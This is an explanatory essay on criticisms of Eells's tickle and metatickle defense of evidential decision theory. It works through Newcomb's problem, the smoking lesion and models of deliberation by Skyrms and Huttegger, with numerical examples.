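# Criticisms of Ellery Eells's tickle defense of evidential decision theory

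## The tickle and metatickle defenses

The tickle defense is meant to protect evidential decision theory (EDT), a general rule for how a rational person should choose when she is unsure what will follow, against cases in which it seems to recommend the wrong choice. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed the best-known version in a 1981 article and a 1982 book. He argued that EDT does not misguide a person who knows her own beliefs and desires, because she can learn nothing more from her act about facts she cannot influence.

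### Two rules of choice

EDT is the rule to choose the act with the highest expected value, using the probabilities of states of the world conditional on the act. Eells (1985), in *Causal Decision Theory*, put it less formally: perform the act that would be the best possible evidence that you will get the good outcomes and avoid the bad ones. Write A for an act, S for a state, D(S & A) for how desirable it is to do A when S holds, and P(S | A) for the probability of S given that one does A. The value of an act is then

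V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × D(S & A),

where the sum runs over all the states.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act expected to bring about the best results, using probabilities of states that the act cannot influence. Its formula differs in one term:

U(A) = Σ P(S) × D(S & A).

The formula can use the unconditional probability P(S) only if the states are of the right kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes David Lewis's version, in which each state is a "dependency hypothesis", a proposition that fully specifies whether and how the agent's present acts can influence each thing she cares about. Because the states already contain all the causal information, the formula does not need conditional probabilities.

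EDT and CDT usually agree, since an act that promotes a good result is usually also a sign of it. They can disagree in a Newcomb problem, a choice in which an act is evidence for a state that it does not cause. The physicist William Newcomb invented the original, and Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already guessed her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

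| | Opaque box empty | Million in opaque box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Suppose the agent believes that the predictor is right nine times out of ten, whichever choice people make. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works through the sums:

V(one box) = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

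V(both boxes) = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

EDT therefore recommends taking one box by a wide margin. The predictor's record does not affect CDT's recommendation. Let p be the agent's probability that the million is already there. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. Taking both is the dominant act, meaning it gives a better result than taking one in every state.

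The conflict arises even with a weak predictor, since with these payoffs EDT favors one box once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that ordinary statistical patterns would make a present-day predictor accurate enough for the two theories to disagree, and that taking both boxes is plainly right in such realistic settings.

Eells also thought that taking both boxes was right, but unlike most who shared that verdict, he thought EDT could deliver it. In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), he tried to show that the evidential rule, correctly applied, gives the same prescriptions as dominance and CDT. Success would allow decision theorists to keep a theory that does not mention causal relations. Even Lewis called EDT simple and conceptually economical in *Causal decision theory* (1981), the paper that set out his rival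 theory.

### The smoking lesion

Readers who find Newcomb's predictor too strange to learn from can consider medical cases with the same structure. In the smoking lesion, a gene causes both a liking for cigarettes and lung cancer, while smoking itself is assumed, contrary to fact, to be harmless. The gene is a common cause of the act and the state correlated with it. Armendt's dissertation *Rational Decision Theory* (1983) lists the case as "Fisher's smoking gene problem", after the statistician R. A. Fisher, who raised the possibility of such a gene in the 1950s.

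An agent who would enjoy smoking is deciding whether to smoke. Smoking would be bad news, because smokers are more likely to carry the gene, so EDT seems to recommend refraining. But she either has the gene or lacks it, and refraining won't remove it. She would be giving up a harmless pleasure for a reassuring sign. Far fewer people will defend this choice than will defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, which is why the medical cases damaged EDT more than Newcomb's problem did.

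A hypothetical population of 1,000 people illustrates the problem and the proposed solution. Half of them carry the gene. Among carriers, 90% feel an urge to smoke, compared with 10% of non-carriers. Whether or not they carry the gene, 90% of people who feel the urge smoke, compared with 10% of those who don't. The people divide as follows.

| | Carriers who smoke | Carriers who abstain | Others who smoke | Others who abstain |
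|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel the urge | 405 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| No urge | 5 | 45 | 45 | 405 |

Of the 500 smokers, 410 carry the gene, so the probability of the gene is 82% given smoking. It is 18% given abstaining. Suppose smoking is worth 10 points to the agent and cancer is worth −100, and assume for simplicity that all carriers and nobody else get cancer. Under EDT, smoking is worth 10 − 82 = −72 and abstaining is worth −18, so she should abstain. Under CDT, the probability of the gene is 50% for both acts, so smoking is worth −40 and abstaining is worth −50, which means she should smoke.

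But these figures apply to an agent who doesn't know whether she has the urge. In the first row of the table, 405 of the 450 people who have the urge and smoke are carriers, as are 45 of the 50 who have the urge and abstain, so the rate is 90% in both groups. In the second row, which covers people without the urge, both rates are 10%. Once the agent knows whether she has the urge, her choice gives her no further evidence about her genes. EDT now values smoking at −80 and abstaining at −90 if she has the urge, and at 0 and −10 if she doesn't. Either way, it recommends smoking, as CDT already did.

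The relation at work here is screening off. A fact T screens off an act from a state when, given T, learning of the act does not change the probability of the state:

P(S | A & T) = P(S | T).

Smoking and the gene are still correlated in the population, and an onlooker who cannot see the urge would be right to treat smoking as evidence of the gene.

### From tickles to metatickles

The urge in this example is a tickle, meaning a noticeable feeling through which the common cause is thought to produce the act. In the chapter *A general defense of PMCEU* of his 1982 book, Eells credits Brian Skyrms with discussing this defense in 1980. PMCEU, the "principle of maximizing conditional expected utility", is Eells's name for EDT. In the example there, a lesion causes both a high intake of cholesterol and hardening of the arteries. Suppose the lesion worked by producing a detectable tickle in the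 taste buds. If a man deciding whether to have eggs benedict for breakfast knew this and checked for the tickle, he would know whether he had the lesion. EDT would then recommend the eggs benedict in either case.

The simple tickle defense requires the agent to feel a tickle, but nothing in the description of a Newcomb problem guarantees one. A gene might influence a person's choices without any distinctive sensation, and nobody supposes that the participants in Newcomb's problem feel a twinge when the million is in the box. A defense that relied on such feelings would protect EDT only in the cases where they occur.

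Eells needed something that every agent in such a problem would have, so he proposed the metatickle, a proposition that describes the agent's own beliefs and desires and plays the same role as a tickle. If a gene leads people to smoke by making them want to, then the desire to smoke is already evidence of the gene, and someone aware of that desire has the evidence before she smokes.

Nozick had noticed this in 1969, in a footnote to the paper that introduced Newcomb's problem. In one of his examples, a man must choose between an academic's life and an athlete's, and an inherited tendency toward the academic life is correlated with a grave inherited disease. The man prefers the academic life. Nozick remarked that this preference should be as strong evidence of the tendency as the choice itself. If the man became an athlete against his preference, just to get better news, his choice would hardly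 show that he lacked the tendency. Nozick treated this as a defect in his example and wondered how to fix it. Eells used the same observation to defend EDT.

The tickle defense also shows that the smoking lesion is an odd example, because EDT gives bad advice in it only if the agent is unsure of her own desires. Eells made this complaint in 1984. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, endorse it and add another. If everyone in the population followed EDT and so abstained, smoking and the lesion would not be correlated. The agent must therefore live among people who decide by some other method, and not know that they do. Yudkowsky and Soares think philosophers should drop the example, but they are not defending EDT, which they think fails in other cases where the tickle defense does not help.

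### Eells's argument

The argument has four premises.

1. The common cause moves a rational agent only through her beliefs and desires.
2. She believes this.
3. She knows those beliefs and desires when she chooses.
4. Once act and state are independent for her, EDT and CDT agree.

Premise 1 rests on a view of rational action that EDT and CDT share. Both theories hold that a rational act is the one that comes out best given the agent's beliefs and desires, so a gene or brain state must affect those beliefs and desires to affect her choice. The exception is a common cause that changes how she decides, for example by making her a worse reasoner or leading her to follow a different rule. Eells ruled this out by assumption. In a passage quoted in Khan's *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), Eells's agent believes that whatever made her rational, including her training and genetic make-up,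 is strong enough to override any such interference.

Premise 2 is needed because the probabilities in EDT are the agent's own. Even if the common cause affected her act only through her desires, she would still treat the act as evidence of the cause if she suspected that the cause influenced the act directly. Premise 3 makes her like the smoker who has noticed the urge. Lewis singled out this premise, replying that a theory of choice should also work for people who lack such self-knowledge.

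Khan sets out the derivation in a few lines. Let C be the proposition that the common cause is present and T the metatickle. By premises 1 and 2, once T is given, the presence or absence of the cause makes no difference to how likely the agent thinks the act:

P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).

By premise 3 she is certain of T, so P(T) = 1 and T can drop out:

P(A | C) = P(A | not-C).

Probabilistic independence is symmetrical. If the cause is no guide to the act, the act is no guide to the cause:

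P(C | A) = P(C | not-A).

The last step runs from the cause to the state, which may be the cancer or the million in the box. It needs the assumption that the act bears on the state only by way of the common cause, and in a Newcomb problem that is part of the set-up. So P(S | A) = P(S) for every act open to her. (Each act must keep some probability above zero, or the conditional probabilities are undefined.)

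Replacing P(S | A) with P(S) in the formula for V gives the formula for U, which is premise 4. In Newcomb's problem, the agent knows her own beliefs and desires, so she assigns the same probability p to the million being in the opaque box whichever act she considers. The expected value under EDT is then $1,000,000 × p for taking one box and $1,000 more for taking both, so she takes both, and by the same reasoning the smoker chooses to smoke.

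The derivation requires only that the agent's act add nothing to what she already knows about the common cause, and this can be true while she remains quite uncertain about that cause. Some presentations suggest a stronger requirement. Huttegger, for example, describes knowledge of the metatickle as providing full information about the common cause. It does in the cholesterol case, where the tickle reveals the lesion for certain, but the smoker with the urge is still only 90% sure that she has the gene.

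Eells's defense conflicts with a common way of specifying Newcomb's problem. Neal stipulates that nothing the participant knows, including any initial inclination toward one box, should affect her probability that the prediction is correct given her choice, which stays at some fixed R whichever act she considers. Suppose Eells is right and, given her metatickle, the chance that the predictor expected one box is s for either act. Then the chance that he predicted correctly is s if she takes one box and 1 − s if she takes both. These can both equal R only when R is one half, meaning the predictor does no better than chance. An onlooker can still trust the predictor's 90% record, but on Eells's premises the agent herself cannot apply it to both of her options, so a defender of the standard problem has to say which of those premises fails.

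### Jeffrey's version

Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* gave EDT its standard form, proposed a related defense in 1981 that does not mention common causes. He thought that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has "at the end of deliberation" (quoted in Huttegger), which may differ from those she began with. She should therefore judge her options by the news value she expects them to have once she has made up her mind.

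Jeffrey's test was whether an act is ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best supposing one has decided on it. Suppose the agent has decided to take only the opaque box. Her decision is already evidence that it contains the million, and taking the transparent box as well would give her little reason to revise that belief. She would be $1,000 better off taking both, so one-boxing fails the test. Suppose instead that she has decided to take both boxes. Leaving the transparent one behind would now cost her $1,000 and improve nothing, so two-boxing passes. The reasoning holds as long as the predictor foresees decisions but cannot separately foresee last-minute slips between decision and act.

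Jeffrey relies on the agent's foreknowledge of her own choice to do the screening off, whereas Eells relied on her knowledge of the attitudes that lead to it. In both accounts, she has that knowledge at the end of deliberation. Huttegger objects that neither account explained how she reaches that point from one where her acts still provide evidence about the state of the world. Eells tried to explain this in 1984 by modeling deliberation as a process in time.

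## Whether agents know their own beliefs and desires

David Lewis, a founder of CDT, complained that EDT recommends an "irrational policy of managing the news". He granted that the tickle defense works for a fully rational agent, at least if full rationality includes self-knowledge, because such an agent can never be in a Newcomb problem. But he objected that decision theory should also apply to people who are only partly rational.

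### The partly rational agent

In a passage that Huttegger quotes, Lewis described two ways an agent can be partly rational. Something besides her beliefs and desires may influence her choices, contrary to premise 1, or she may be unable to tell exactly how strong her beliefs and desires are before she acts, contrary to premise 3. Either way she can face a Newcomb problem, and Lewis thought it fair to ask what she should choose and whether her imperfect methods would lead her to choose it.

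Even fairly good self-knowledge may not be enough. In the smoking example, smoking was worth 10 points and cancer −100, so EDT recommends smoking only if the gene is less than ten percentage points more likely given smoking than given abstaining. Suppose the agent feels something but isn't sure it is the urge. With the same population figures as before, her options look like this.

| How sure she is that she has the urge | Chance of the gene if she smokes | Chance of the gene if she abstains | Value of smoking under EDT | Value of abstaining under EDT |
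|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 18% | −72 | −18 |
| 90% | 89% | 50% | −79 | −50 |
| 99% | 90% | 83% | −80 | −83 |
| 100% | 90% | 90% | −80 | −90 |

When she is 90% sure, EDT still recommends abstaining by a wide margin, because abstaining would be a strong sign that she had misread her own feelings. The recommendation changes only when she is about 98.4% sure. The exact figure depends on the payoffs, but Lewis's agent who "cannot quite tell" what she wants is a problem for EDT.

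Eells could answer that he defended EDT only for agents who know their own beliefs and desires. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes him as claiming that EDT gives correct prescriptions if the decision maker monitors her deliberation properly, which includes having this knowledge. Eells's disagreement with Lewis is then about whether a theory of rational choice may impose such a condition.

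Huttegger thinks the tickle defense may assume that agents know their own beliefs and desires, since every theory of rational choice is demanding. To apply causal decision theory, an agent needs a probability for each dependency hypothesis, so she has to identify and weigh all the relevant causal relationships, which may also be too hard for most people. He therefore compares the best versions of evidential and causal decision theory as guides for an agent who can follow them, and treats how well real people can do so as a separate question.

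This is a reasonable way to compare two ideals, but it doesn't remove the difficulty in the table. The smoker there has no false beliefs about causes, since she knows that smoking is harmless and that the gene does the damage. She is unsure only about herself, yet that is enough for EDT to recommend that she not smoke, whereas CDT recommends smoking in every row.

Huttegger also suspects that critics exaggerate how hard self-knowledge is. He borrows a point Robert Stalnaker made about game theory in 1996. Stalnaker found it unclear how anyone could act on beliefs she couldn't access by introspection, and added that the access need not be conscious: "if beliefs can be unconscious, so can beliefs about beliefs". A smoker might register the strength of her craving, and adjust her probability of having the gene, without being able to put either into words. This makes premise 3 less demanding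 than it sounds, but it gives no reason to think that people register their desires with anything like 98% confidence.

### Causes that bypass desire

According to premises 1 and 2, the common cause affects a rational agent's act only through her beliefs and desires, and she believes this. This view seems natural, at least for smoking. Ahmed (2014), in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, a book-length defense of EDT, argues that a lesion would most plausibly cause smoking by changing what a person wants and believes. Similar cases are common in real life. For instance, smoking itself is thought to strengthen the desire to smoke by activating the brain's reward pathway.

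Bas van Fraassen suggested a version of the smoking case in which the gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking, perhaps without affecting the desire to smoke at all. An agent could then know her desires perfectly and still learn something about her genes from finding herself smoking.

Suppose, for example, that half the population carries the gene and that half of each group tries to smoke. Of those who try, 90% of carriers succeed but only 10% of non-carriers do. Then 90% of smokers carry the gene, compared with about 37% of non-smokers, so EDT seems to recommend not smoking.

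Ahmed replies in a footnote that the agent can choose only whether to try to smoke, not whether to smoke. In the invented population, people who try are no more likely to carry the gene than people who don't, so her chance of carrying it is 50% either way. Under EDT, trying is worth −45 points (a 50% chance of the 10-point pleasure, less 50 for the risk of cancer) and not trying is worth −50, so EDT correctly recommends trying. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who rejects other parts of Ahmed's defense in *Realistic Newcomb Problems* (2021), accepts this reply.

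The reply works only if trying is uncorrelated with the gene. If the gene also made people more likely to try, whatever they wanted, Ahmed would have no earlier act to appeal to. Such people would be like the agent Lewis describes, whose choices are influenced by something besides her beliefs and desires. Huttegger concedes that she need not be irrational. She may believe that a predictor knows more than she does about how she makes decisions, and so trust his forecast over anything she can work out from her own attitudes.

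Huttegger says that an agent acts with "integrity" if her choice rests purely on her probabilities, her desires and the decision rule she accepts as correct. Someone who knows all her relevant attitudes and still treats her act as evidence about the past is in a peculiar position, he argues, because she does not see herself as acting with integrity. She regards her choice partly as an observer would, as the product of hidden factors. Huttegger thinks that decision theory is best suited to agents who act with integrity, and that Eells's idea can work for them.

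The amount of suspicion an agent can have before the defense fails depends on the payoffs. In the smoking example, she can tolerate a gap of ten percentage points between the two probabilities of the gene. In Newcomb's problem, the gap can be only a tenth of a percentage point, because the sure $1,000 is a thousandth of the possible million. An agent who thinks there is even a small chance that the predictor can see something in her that she can't will probably exceed that limit. Premise 2 therefore has to hold almost exactly in Newcomb's problem, the case that made the dispute famous.

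Schwarz describes a case in which such a suspicion would be quite reasonable. You have swallowed a pill that stops you from forming memories for a few minutes. An experimenter shows you a transparent box containing $10 and an opaque box containing either $1,000 or nothing. Your winnings will go to your favorite charity. He tells you that you faced the same choice yesterday, also after taking the pill, and that he filled the opaque box today only if you took that box alone yesterday. You have seen him correctly predict other people's choices. Schwarz thinks that many people in this position would be more than 80% confident that he was telling the truth.

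An agent may know that she wants more money for the charity without knowing whether she is the sort of person who takes one box. Her way of reasoning about the problem could link yesterday's choice to today's, and Eells excluded common causes that change how an agent decides. He could reply that an agent who is certain she followed EDT on both days also knows how she reasons. But then she has to know her habits of reasoning as well as her beliefs and desires.

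### Problems for an ideal agent

Perfect self-knowledge doesn't remove every difficulty. Suppose the agent regards the predictor as infallible. No evidence can lower her estimate of his reliability, since learning a new fact never reduces a probability of one. For any metatickle T that leaves both choices possible,

P(million | one box & T) = 1

P(million | both boxes & T) = 0.

In this case, T screens off nothing, and EDT recommends taking one box no matter how well the agent knows her own beliefs and desires. Eells's premises can all be true only if T rules out one of the two acts, in which case she is already certain what she will do.

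It is also unclear what an ideal agent could learn by deliberating. If her probabilities are coherent and she sees every logical consequence of her beliefs, the result of a calculation is not new evidence for her. The expected value of an act follows by arithmetic from her probabilities and desires, so if she knows those, she already knows which act has the higher value. This matters for one version of Eells's argument, as Sobel describes it, in which the agent calculates the values of her options, inclines tentatively toward one, and then recalculates in light of that inclination. If she learns nothing from the first calculation, she has no new information to use in the second.

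Eells has an answer in the medical cases. A person's strong desire for a cigarette is a fact about her, not a result of arithmetic, so learning of it can change her probability of having the gene. It is harder to identify a corresponding discovery in Newcomb's problem. Nearly everyone who faces it wants more money, and people who take one box don't want it any less than people who take both. Any difference in their attitudes is more likely to be in what they believe about the problem or how they reason about it, and an ideal agent should not need a calculation to discover either.

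An ideal agent may even have no choice left to make. Suppose she knows her beliefs and desires and is certain that she will act rationally on them. She can then infer which act she will perform, and give it a probability of one and every other act a probability of zero. The probability of the million given any of those other acts is undefined, so EDT cannot compare them with the act she expects to perform. The derivation of Eells's conclusion required each act to have a nonzero probability, but his premises, in their strongest form, may rule this out.

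A defender can allow a small chance that the agent will slip and do something else. The conditional probabilities are then defined, but EDT's recommendation depends on what a slip would be evidence of. If slips are random, they are not evidence about the predictor's forecast or the gene, and Eells gets the result he wants. But if the gene makes slips more likely, they are evidence of the gene, much as in van Fraassen's case.

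Some formal models of AI agents are designed so that the agent cannot be certain what it will do. The agent looks for a proof of what it will do and, if it finds one, does something else. Such an agent can have a full description of its own program and still be unable to foresee its act, so the act remains evidence of what a good predictor expected.

### Following a rule without knowing one's desires

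Ahmed uses the tickle defense for a narrower purpose than Eells did. He defends taking one box in Newcomb's original problem, as Weirich (2015) notes in a review of his book, so he does not want EDT to recommend both boxes. In his chapter on the defense, he asks whether EDT gives obviously bad advice in any realistic case. He accepts versions of the prisoner's dilemma as realistic Newcomb problems, but thinks neither answer is obviously wrong. That leaves the smoking lesion, where abstaining does seem obviously wrong.

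Ahmed argues that the smoker would know her desires, citing Paul Horwich, who had argued against CDT in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* (1985). The argument is that nobody could apply a decision rule without full information about her own probabilities and desires. An agent who didn't know how much she wanted a cigarette would have no value for that desire to put into the formula.

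Schwarz thinks this is confused. EDT requires an agent to choose the act with the highest expected value given her actual beliefs and desires, but it doesn't require her to know what that value is. One can easily imagine someone who always chooses the right act by this standard while knowing nothing about her own beliefs and desires. Ahmed's own account seems to allow for such a person. Earlier in the book he treats beliefs and desires as a summary of the agent's preferences, and relies on a theorem that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions can be described as maximizing expected value. Those conditions don't include self-knowledge.

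Huttegger takes the opposite view in a note. He is interested in decision theories as guides, and an agent can be guided by a theory only if it has access to the quantities in the theory's formula. Schwarz and Huttegger can both be right, because an agent can conform to a rule without being guided by it, as a cyclist conforms to the laws of balance without knowing them. Eells needs an agent whom EDT guides, and that is a real restriction on his conclusion. The restriction also excludes Lewis's partly rational agent, who tries to follow the rule but has only rough estimates to work with.

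Ahmed has a further argument that doesn't require the smoker to know all her desires. As Schwarz reconstructs it, it begins by supposing that EDT does advise her not to smoke, and it credits her with knowing two things:

1. Smoking would be worse news than abstaining.
2. If she abstains, it will be for that reason.

Suppose that she abstains. She learns only that she did so because smoking was bad news. She may infer that she is inclined to follow EDT, but this has no bearing on her genes, so the probability that she has the gene does not change. Her earlier probability was a weighted average of the probabilities given smoking and given abstaining, so if abstaining leaves it unchanged, smoking must too. Smoking is then no worse news than abstaining, which contradicts her reason for abstaining.

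Schwarz isn't sure that he follows every step, so he tests the argument by building a case that it ought to rule out. In his Smoking Lesion 2, a gene causes cancer and, separately, a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than avoid both. Everyone else has at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent is not a carrier, but she doesn't know this. She slightly prefers smoking to not smoking, and cares much more about avoiding cancer.

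Suppose smoking is worth 200 points to carriers of the gene and 10 to everyone else, and cancer is worth −100 to all. Half the population carries the gene, and everyone follows EDT. Carriers smoke, because they come out 100 points ahead even if cancer is certain, and the others abstain. Smoking would be proof that our agent has the gene, so EDT values smoking at −90 and abstaining at 0. CDT puts the chance of the gene at 50% for both acts, and values smoking at −40 and abstaining at −50. EDT therefore recommends abstaining and CDT recommends smoking, even though everyone is rational by EDT's standard and the gene influences smoking only through desire.

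Ahmed's argument doesn't apply to this case because the agent doesn't know whether smoking would be worse news than abstaining. Smoking would be better news on balance if she is a carrier, and she can't tell whether she is.

To do the sum above, however, she must give smoking a value of 10, and anyone who knows that she values it at 10 knows that she isn't a carrier. She would then smoke. Smoking Lesion 2 therefore needs an agent who conforms to EDT without consulting her own desires, as Schwarz's earlier objection allowed. This makes it a good counterexample to EDT as a standard for judging acts, but a much weaker one to EDT as a guide. The case looks acceptable to Schwarz, though he is not fully convinced that it is coherent.

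Ahmed might dismiss as unrealistic a case in which an agent acts on desires they don't know they have. Schwarz disagrees, since many popular theories in psychology hold that people do this. He also thinks the case doesn't need to be realistic, because any coherent case in which EDT gives clearly bad advice is a problem for the theory. This second reply is outside the scope of Ahmed's chapter, but it applies to Eells, who wanted EDT to agree with CDT for rational agents in general, however unusual their circumstances.

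Ahmed also suggests that an agent who starts out ignorant of her desire would discover it by deliberating. As she comes to favor smoking, she grows confident that she will smoke and can infer that she has the desire. Schwarz replies that this information comes too late or is too little. Once she is certain that she will smoke, she has made up her mind, and the value of abstaining is undefined. Before then, smoking is still evidence that she has the gene. In the original population, raising her confidence that she will smoke from 50% to 90% raises her probability of having the gene from 50% to about 76%. But the gene remains 82% likely if she smokes and 18% likely if she doesn't, so EDT still recommends abstaining. This calculation assumes that her growing confidence doesn't change those two conditional probabilities, whereas Eells thought that deliberation would make them converge.

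## Whether deliberation leads the evidentialist to the causal choice

Lewis objected that many people lack self-knowledge. Even if an agent in Newcomb's problem can learn her beliefs and desires by deliberating, she begins unsure what she will do, and at that stage her choice is still evidence of what the predictor foresaw. Eells needs deliberation to end this evidential connection and lead her to take both boxes. In 1982 Brian Skyrms built a model of deliberation in which this usually doesn't happen, though he granted Eells that her choice stops being evidence once she is certain of it.

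### Skyrms's model

The model tracks the agent's choice probability, her current probability that she will end up choosing a given act. In Newcomb's problem, let x be her probability of taking both boxes. She compares the values of the two acts under EDT and becomes a little more confident that she will choose the one with the higher value. This change is evidence about what the predictor foresaw, so she revises her beliefs about whether the million is there and compares the acts again. She adjusts x because she expects to follow EDT, and an act's current value is her best estimate of its final value.

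The outcome depends on how much more probable the million is given one box than given both. If this gap never changes, one box always looks better and she ends up certain of taking it. But a fixed gap would conflict with Eells's point that her act should give her less evidence as she learns more about herself. Skyrms therefore let the gap vary with x and shrink to zero as x approaches zero or one. Jeffrey had already argued that an act gives the agent little evidence once she has decided on it. This assumption should also be acceptable to Eells, who wrote in 1984 that at the moment of choice her choice probability would naturally be "very close to 1 or very close to 0" (quoted in Huttegger).

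For a worked example, let the gap be

d = 3.2 × x × (1 − x).

At x = 0.5 this gives a gap of 0.8, the difference between 90% and 10% in the original example. The advantage of taking one box is

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = $1,000,000 × d − $1,000,

so the acts tie when d is 0.001.

| Probability of taking both boxes (x) | Gap (d) | Advantage of one box under EDT | Direction of x |
|---|---|---|---|
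| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | −$680 | rises |
| 0.0003 | 0.001 | $0 | rests |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | $30,680 | falls |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | $799,000 | falls |
| 0.99 | 0.032 | $30,680 | falls |
| 0.9997 | 0.001 | $0 | rests |
| 0.9999 | 0.0003 | −$680 | rises |

From almost any starting point, x settles near 0.0003. If it drifts above that value, taking one box looks better and x falls back, and if it drifts below, taking both looks better and x rises again. The other resting point, near 0.9997, is unstable because a small drift in either direction grows. Only an agent who starts above it ends up certain of taking both boxes, so an agent who starts out 99% sure of taking both ends up almost certain to take only one.

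Skyrms described an agent in this position as almost sure of taking one box but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Harper (1993), in *Dynamic Deliberation*, suggests reading such a state as the best estimate of what she would do if she had to choose at once. Here that means about three chances in 10,000 of taking both boxes. Huttegger thinks both acts are arguably permissible for her. On either reading, she has not reached CDT's verdict, which rules out taking one box. A causalist who deliberated in the same way would become certain of taking both.

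The exact figures depend on the formula I chose for the gap, but the pattern holds for any gap that changes continuously, is large in the middle and vanishes at both ends, because it must pass through 0.001 on each side. The precise rule for adjusting x also matters little. Harper reports a general result of Skyrms's that, with continuous feedback, a resting point for one rule that "seeks the good" is a resting point for all such rules. A rule seeks the good if it raises an act's probability only when that act is better than the agent's current mixture of acts, and raises the total probability of all the acts that are better than the mixture.

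The smoker does slightly better, because EDT recommends smoking once the gap between her two probabilities of having the gene falls below ten percentage points. If the gap starts at the original 64 points when she is evenly divided, and shrinks in the same way, her probability of smoking settles at about 4%.

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, considers an agent with a stronger kind of self-knowledge. She is certain from the start that she will choose an act that maximizes expected utility, and she knows how she would break a tie. She must then be certain that she will choose a ratifiable act. In Newcomb's problem the only ratifiable act is taking both boxes, so she starts with x at one and has nothing to deliberate about. But Skyrms uses causal expected utility here, so the result gives little help to Eells, whose agent expects to follow EDT.

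### Eells's appeal to urgency

Eells replied in 1984 with his own model. He kept the assumption that the gap closes as the agent becomes certain of her act, but dropped Skyrms's rule for adjusting x and gave the agent a sense of urgency. An agent who wants to decide quickly won't stay undecided for long late in her deliberation, so she won't remain at Skyrms's resting point. Eells argued that she would end up taking both boxes.

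It isn't obvious why urgency should favor taking both boxes. At x = 0.0003, she can make up her mind fastest by settling on one box. To become certain by small steps that she will take both, she would have to cross nearly the whole range in which EDT favors taking one.

Deliberating in large steps could lead the evidentialist to take both boxes, and Khan notes that Eells's approach, unlike Skyrms's, is discontinuous. Suppose an agent jumps to near-certainty of whichever act looks better. From x = 0.5, she becomes nearly certain that she will take one box. The gap is then almost zero, so taking both boxes looks nearly $1,000 better, and she becomes nearly certain that she will do that instead. The gap is still almost zero, so taking both boxes still looks better and she stops. But each jump has to land within about 0.0003 of certainty. A more cautious agent with the same beliefs and desires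 could return to Skyrms's resting point.

Huttegger objects that Eells's argument depends on whether the agent rushes or procrastinates. That is a fact about how she deliberates, and EDT has no place for it among her preferences over outcomes. Huttegger therefore thinks Eells has developed a new theory that borrows from EDT, when the aim was to show that EDT itself agrees with CDT. In a note, he also doubts that urgency alone would lead her to take both boxes.

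Including the harm of delay in the values of the acts would not meet the objection if that harm is the same whichever act she goes on to choose. It would then lower both values equally, which might give her a reason to stop deliberating but no reason to prefer taking both boxes.

### Huttegger's model

Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule for adjusting x but changes the assumption about the gap. Skyrms had tied the gap to x, so it could close only if the agent became certain of an act. Huttegger sees nothing in Eells's idea that requires this. An agent might finish deliberating undecided and still have learned everything she could about the million from her attitudes. But Skyrms's agent finishes with the gap still open, so Huttegger doubts that the model is faithful to the idea of a metatickle.

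In his own model, a separate process called the "independence dynamics" closes the gap between the two conditional probabilities. The higher one falls and the lower one rises, and once they are equal they stay equal. The process represents the agent's growing knowledge of her own inclinations, and it continues when the acts tie.

Suppose that the gap starts at 0.8 and halves with each round of deliberation, whatever happens to x. After nine rounds it is about 0.0016, and EDT still favors one box by about $560. After ten it is about 0.0008, and EDT favors both boxes by about $220. The gap keeps shrinking, so EDT continues to favor both boxes, and x, which had been falling, rises toward one. It does so however far it fell, unless it reached exactly zero, where some rules of deliberation would keep it.

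Skyrms's agent would have stopped deliberating when the two options tied. Huttegger asks why a rational person would stop there, when her act is still evidence about the million and further thought might uncover something relevant. He adds that even if she did pause, her act becoming even slightly weaker evidence would make taking both boxes look better than taking one, and she would start deliberating again.

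Her final opinion about the million depends on details that Huttegger leaves open. In his simplest version, the two conditional probabilities always add up to one, so they meet at 50% and she ends up giving the million a 50% chance. He treats this as an artifact of the simplification. If the probabilities can move separately, she might grow certain that the opaque box is empty as she grows certain of taking both. She takes both boxes in either case, and only her expected winnings differ.

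The argument depends mostly on the independence dynamics. If the gap closes, dominance ensures that EDT will recommend both boxes, and x only has to adjust to that recommendation. The model shows that an agent can come to choose both boxes while following EDT at every step, even when EDT first favors taking one. It also shows that the gap need not close completely for this to happen. But it doesn't specify what she learns in each round, which was already hard to say in Newcomb's problem.

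Huttegger argues that an evidentialist should expect deliberation to lead her to the causal choice if she believes that deliberation produces information and that her attitudes will eventually capture everything her act could reveal. He accepts that these beliefs may be false. Deliberation that goes in circles may not produce information, and hidden factors may influence her choice in ways that the predictor can detect but she can't.

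In that case the gap may stop shrinking too soon. If it stops at 0.01, EDT favors one box by $9,000, and she ends up certain of taking one. If it stops at 0.0005, she still takes both. Skyrms's 1990 paper proves that no coherent, continuous model of deliberation can make EDT and CDT agree from every starting point.

Huttegger argues that hidden factors are awkward for the causalist too. She will still take both boxes and get the extra $1,000, but she won't believe that her probabilities and desires alone determine what she does. As he puts it, she "may choose correctly for the wrong reasons".

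### Death in Damascus

Closing the gap settles Newcomb's problem because taking both boxes is dominant. It may settle much less where no act is dominant, as Sobel argued with his popcorn problem in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*. Khan tests Huttegger's model on another such case, Death in Damascus. Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced that case in the 1978 paper that also introduced CDT, according to Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019).

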